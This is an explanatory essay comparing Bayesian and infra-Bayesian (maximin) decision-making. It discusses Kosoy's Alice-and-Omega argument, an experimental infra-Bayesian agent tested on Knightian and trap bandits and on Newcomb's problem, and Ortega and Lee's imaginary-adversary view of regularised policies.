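Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that someone who follows Wald's minimax rule may have preferences that violate expected utility theory, but always chooses as if maximising expected utility. Ellsberg's box of red and blue balls gives an example of such preferences. A maximin agent that knows nothing about the proportion of colours prefers a known 0.49 chance of a prize to a bet on red or a bet on blue for the same prize. No single prior can explain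 both preferences.

Suppose an experimenter fills the box, announces both choices in advance and then tosses a fair coin to decide which one counts. Taking the known chance in both choices wins with probability 0.49. Betting on red in one and blue in the other wins with probability 1/2, whatever is in the box. The maximin agent therefore bets on the colours, as does a Bayesian who thinks red and blue are equally likely.

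The least favourable prior depends on the payoff. It is q = 0 for "d is 1", q = 1 for "d is 0" and q = 1/2 for "a equals d". An agent with one fixed goal can replace the adversarial variable with a suitable probability, as long as it also chooses correctly among the policies optimal for that prior. But an ambidistribution has to give the guaranteed value of every payoff, so no single prior can replace it.

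### Alice's bets

Kosoy has used a story about a Bayesian called Alice to argue against relying on a prior. Every prior has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so Alice never randomises. She accepts any bet if she can choose which side to take, because at least one side has an expected payoff of zero or more. Omega, who knows more than Alice and can predict her, offers only bets on which she will pick the wrong side, so she loses indefinitely. She may in some sense know that Omega is cheating her, but Kosoy argues that her Bayesian principles give her no grounds for refusing.

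One reader replied that being offered a bet is evidence that the other side expects to win. The reader added that randomising is a well-understood response to an opponent who predicts one's choices, and saw no reason why a Bayesian couldn't do it.

This reply works if Alice has a suitable hypothesis. One side of every bet is worth taking only if the result doesn't depend on which side she takes. Suppose Alice instead estimates the chance that whichever side she picks will win, starting from a uniform prior. After k losses in a row, her estimate is 1/(k + 2). At even odds she is willing to take the first bet, but after losing it her estimate is 1/3, so she refuses the next. She doesn't need to know the answers that Omega knows.

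If Alice has to play "a equals d", randomising can still be optimal under a single world-model. Suppose she models Omega as knowing the probability p with which she sets a to 1, being unable to see the draw, and always setting d to the value that a is less likely to take. Her expected payoff is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, so p = 1/2 is the only optimal policy.

Kosoy answers the suggestion that Alice could randomise by saying that the alternative, then called "quasi-Bayesianism", in effect already does this. Its policies are optimal for a prior that is in equilibrium with them. Other policies can also be optimal for that prior, so the prior alone doesn't determine the right one.

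The disagreement is therefore mostly about which hypotheses we can expect a Bayesian to have. Kosoy calls Bayesian agents dogmatic because they rule out any environment too complex for them to simulate. A Bayesian who has thought of predictors can model "my choice will be wrong" without simulating Omega, but may be unprepared for some other dependence between its choice and the environment. A credal set can cover many such dependences without listing each one, though some of those it covers would never occur.

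### An infra-Bayesian agent in software

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. Their agent stores the corner points of its infradistribution, each of which is an affine measure. It can combine hypotheses in a weighted mixture or an unweighted union. In each round, it considers a grid of policies, including randomized ones, and picks the one with the best worst case. It then acts and updates.

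The first experiment compared a Bayesian agent with an agent that had a single affine measure and the same hypotheses and prior. In four two-armed bandits, the two agents' results were identical when they used the same random seeds. With only one measure there is no worst case to choose, so the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

In a test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chooses both probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that the probabilities are at one particular corner of the allowed range, and arm 1 is the better choice only at the corner where its probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4.

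The intervals determine the worst-case regret relative to the better arm. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has a worst-case regret of 0.3 per round, which occurs when the probabilities for arms 1 and 2 are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 has a worst-case regret of 0.5 per round, which occurs when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

This is a weak test of Bayesian methods because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2. Maximin also does not minimise worst-case regret. Pulling arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise limits the regret to about 0.19 per round, although it lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.4 to about 0.36.

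Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α predicts this choice with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is

10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

The expected payoff rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. The agent chose the optimal policy on both sides of this threshold. At α = 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both because it treats the contents of the box as beyond its influence.

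But the infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so nothing in the problem was adversarial and there was nothing to learn. The agent succeeded because its model let the prediction depend on its policy, and a single world-model can allow this too. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world, also recommends taking one box here. Aryal and colleagues object that evidential decision theory gets the causal structure wrong and can fail in similar problems.

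Their "trap bandit" compares the agents more directly. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. "Greedy" agents pick the arm that looks best. Agents using Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

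| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
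| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These numbers fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of a trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and an average loss of 9.6. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equals the loss from pulling the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

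On those numbers, once the agent knows which arm pays more often, pulling that arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids the arm if it gives a risky world a probability above 4 per cent. The Bayesian agents that did badly started with a probability of 1 per cent, when the true probability was 99 per cent.

The software handles only problems in which no state changes, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Continuous states and large hypothesis classes remain open problems, and Aryal and colleagues say that work on multi-step decisions is partly under way.

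### An imaginary adversary in a single-agent problem

Some methods that use a single world-model already contain a limited adversary. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, study an agent that lacks the resources to compare all its options. It starts from a default policy p₀ and pays a cost for moving away from it. Its objective, called the free energy, is

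Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · log[ p(x) / p₀(x) ],

where U(x) is the payoff of option x and p(x) is the probability of choosing it. The larger the positive number β, the cheaper it is to depart from the default. The best policy makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x) · e^(βU(x)), so it favours good options without excluding the others.

Ortega and Lee prove that maximising the free energy gives the same policy as solving

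max over p of min over C of { Σ p(x) · [U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x) · e^(βC(x)) }.

An imaginary adversary subtracts an amount C(x) from the value of each option, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The proof applies the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which rewrites a convex function as a maximum of linear ones, to the agent's penalty for leaving the default policy. This produces the adversary's minimisation. The adversary's best choice of C(x) is (1/β) · log[ p(x)/p₀(x) ], plus a constant that is the same for every option. The adversary therefore subtracts most from the options whose probability the agent has raised most.

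Suppose d is 1 with probability 0.9, the default is a fair coin toss and β is 2. Setting a to 1 is worth 0.9 and setting it to 0 is worth 0.1. The best policy sets a to 1 with probability 0.83. The adversary takes 0.255 from the first option and adds 0.545 to the second, so both are worth 0.645. Ortega and Lee show that the adversary always makes the agent indifferent, as an opponent does in a Nash equilibrium.

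Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend the result to decisions over many steps and describe which changes the adversary can make. The costs in each state have to satisfy

Σ p₀(x) · e^(βC(x)) ≤ 1.

For any changes to the reward within this limit, the agent is guaranteed at least its free energy, here 0.645. In one example, an agent walks through a grid towards a reward while avoiding water. Just before the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. As β grows, the policy becomes almost deterministic and withstands only smaller reductions in reward.

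This adversary is much weaker than the opponent who sets d. The limit on its costs means that it can't lower the payoff averaged over the default policy. Changing the probability of d raises the payoff of one option by exactly as much as it lowers that of the other. With a fair coin toss as the default, every such change breaks the limit. The example policy's payoff is only 0.17 if d is always 0, far below the 0.645. As β falls to 0, the agent returns to the fair coin toss, which is the maximin policy in this game but not in general. In Poole's penalty kick, for instance, the maximin policy is for the kicker to choose right with probability 8/15.

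The formula has another use if we let β be negative as well. The best free energy is

(1/β) · log Σ p₀(x) · e^(βU(x)).

The value tends to the highest payoff as β goes to +∞, to the average payoff as β goes to 0, and to the lowest payoff as β goes to −∞. If the payoff is 1 when a bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and both bit values are equally likely by default, these limits are 1, 1/2 and 0, which are the values of the controllable, stochastic and adversarial bits. Ortega and Lee point out that a decision tree can nest such steps, which would let each variable have its own β.

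Values of β between these extremes describe partial control. At β = 5 the bit's value is about 0.86, but doubling the payoff raises it to 1.86 instead of 1.73. The function is monotone and constant-additive but not homogeneous, so it belongs to Kosoy's looser class of ambidistributions.

### What a wrong label costs

The designer has to supply a judgement about d in either representation. A single world-model needs a probability for d, while a three-way representation needs the designer to treat d as adversarial and state what it may depend on. In the trap bandit, for example, Aryal and colleagues assigned no probability to the risk of a trap, but assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm gave more reward.

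An agent that mislabels a variable can pay too much for a bet or sell one for too little. For example, if a ticket pays 1 when a bit is 1, an agent that wrongly believes it controls the bit will pay up to 1 for the ticket. The ticket is worth 1/2 if the bit is a fair coin, and may be worth nothing if an opponent sets the bit. An agent that mistakes a controllable bit for a fair coin would sell the ticket for 0.6, although it could have set the bit to 1 and collected 1.

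In the trap bandit, misplaced confidence made the greedy Bayesian's median regret 600 higher than the infra-Bayesian agent's, while unnecessary caution added about 39 to the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret. If we treat these differences in medians as differences in means, caution is worthwhile when the chance of such misplaced confidence is above about 6 per cent. But anyone who can estimate that chance could put it into a prior and use a single world-model.

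Mistaking an opponent for a coin is also easier to detect than mistaking a coin for an opponent, because the agent gets less than it predicted. In the repeated game, for example, it expected at least 1/2 and received 0. An agent that treats a coin as an opponent gets at least what it was guaranteed, so no outcome contradicts its assumption. This is why the infra-Bayesian agent in the Knightian bandit keeps pulling arm 2 however often arm 1 does better. To learn otherwise, it would need a narrower hypothesis that the evidence could support.

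### Computing and learning

For a single decision under known probabilities, the agent calculates the expected value of each option and chooses the option with the highest value. To find a maximin policy, it has to solve a linear programming problem that considers all the options and all the opponent's replies together.

The difference grows when there are many steps. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) studies a Bayesian agent that doesn't know which prior to use in a Markov decision process. Finding the worst-case prior requires solving a stochastic zero-sum game. In an sa-rectangular process, where nature's choices are separate for each state and action, the agent only has to find the worst distribution for each action in turn. For formulas over bits, the complexity class is PSPACE with or without an opponent added to the coins.

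Free-energy policies have a practical advantage. Ortega and Lee note that an agent can randomly sample an action from the best policy without calculating the payoff of every option.

Learning guarantees are also somewhat weaker with an adversary. Appel and Kosoy describe their bounds for robust decisions as not quite as tight as those for the ordinary setting. The two kinds of bound also measure regret against different standards, which are the best arm in an ordinary bandit and the guaranteed value in Kosoy's imprecise bandits.

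A robust learner can therefore have low regret by one measure and high regret by the other. If the arms in the Knightian bandit always pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, the agent that pulls arm 2 has no regret relative to its guaranteed 0.4. Relative to the better arm, it loses an expected 0.3 in every round.
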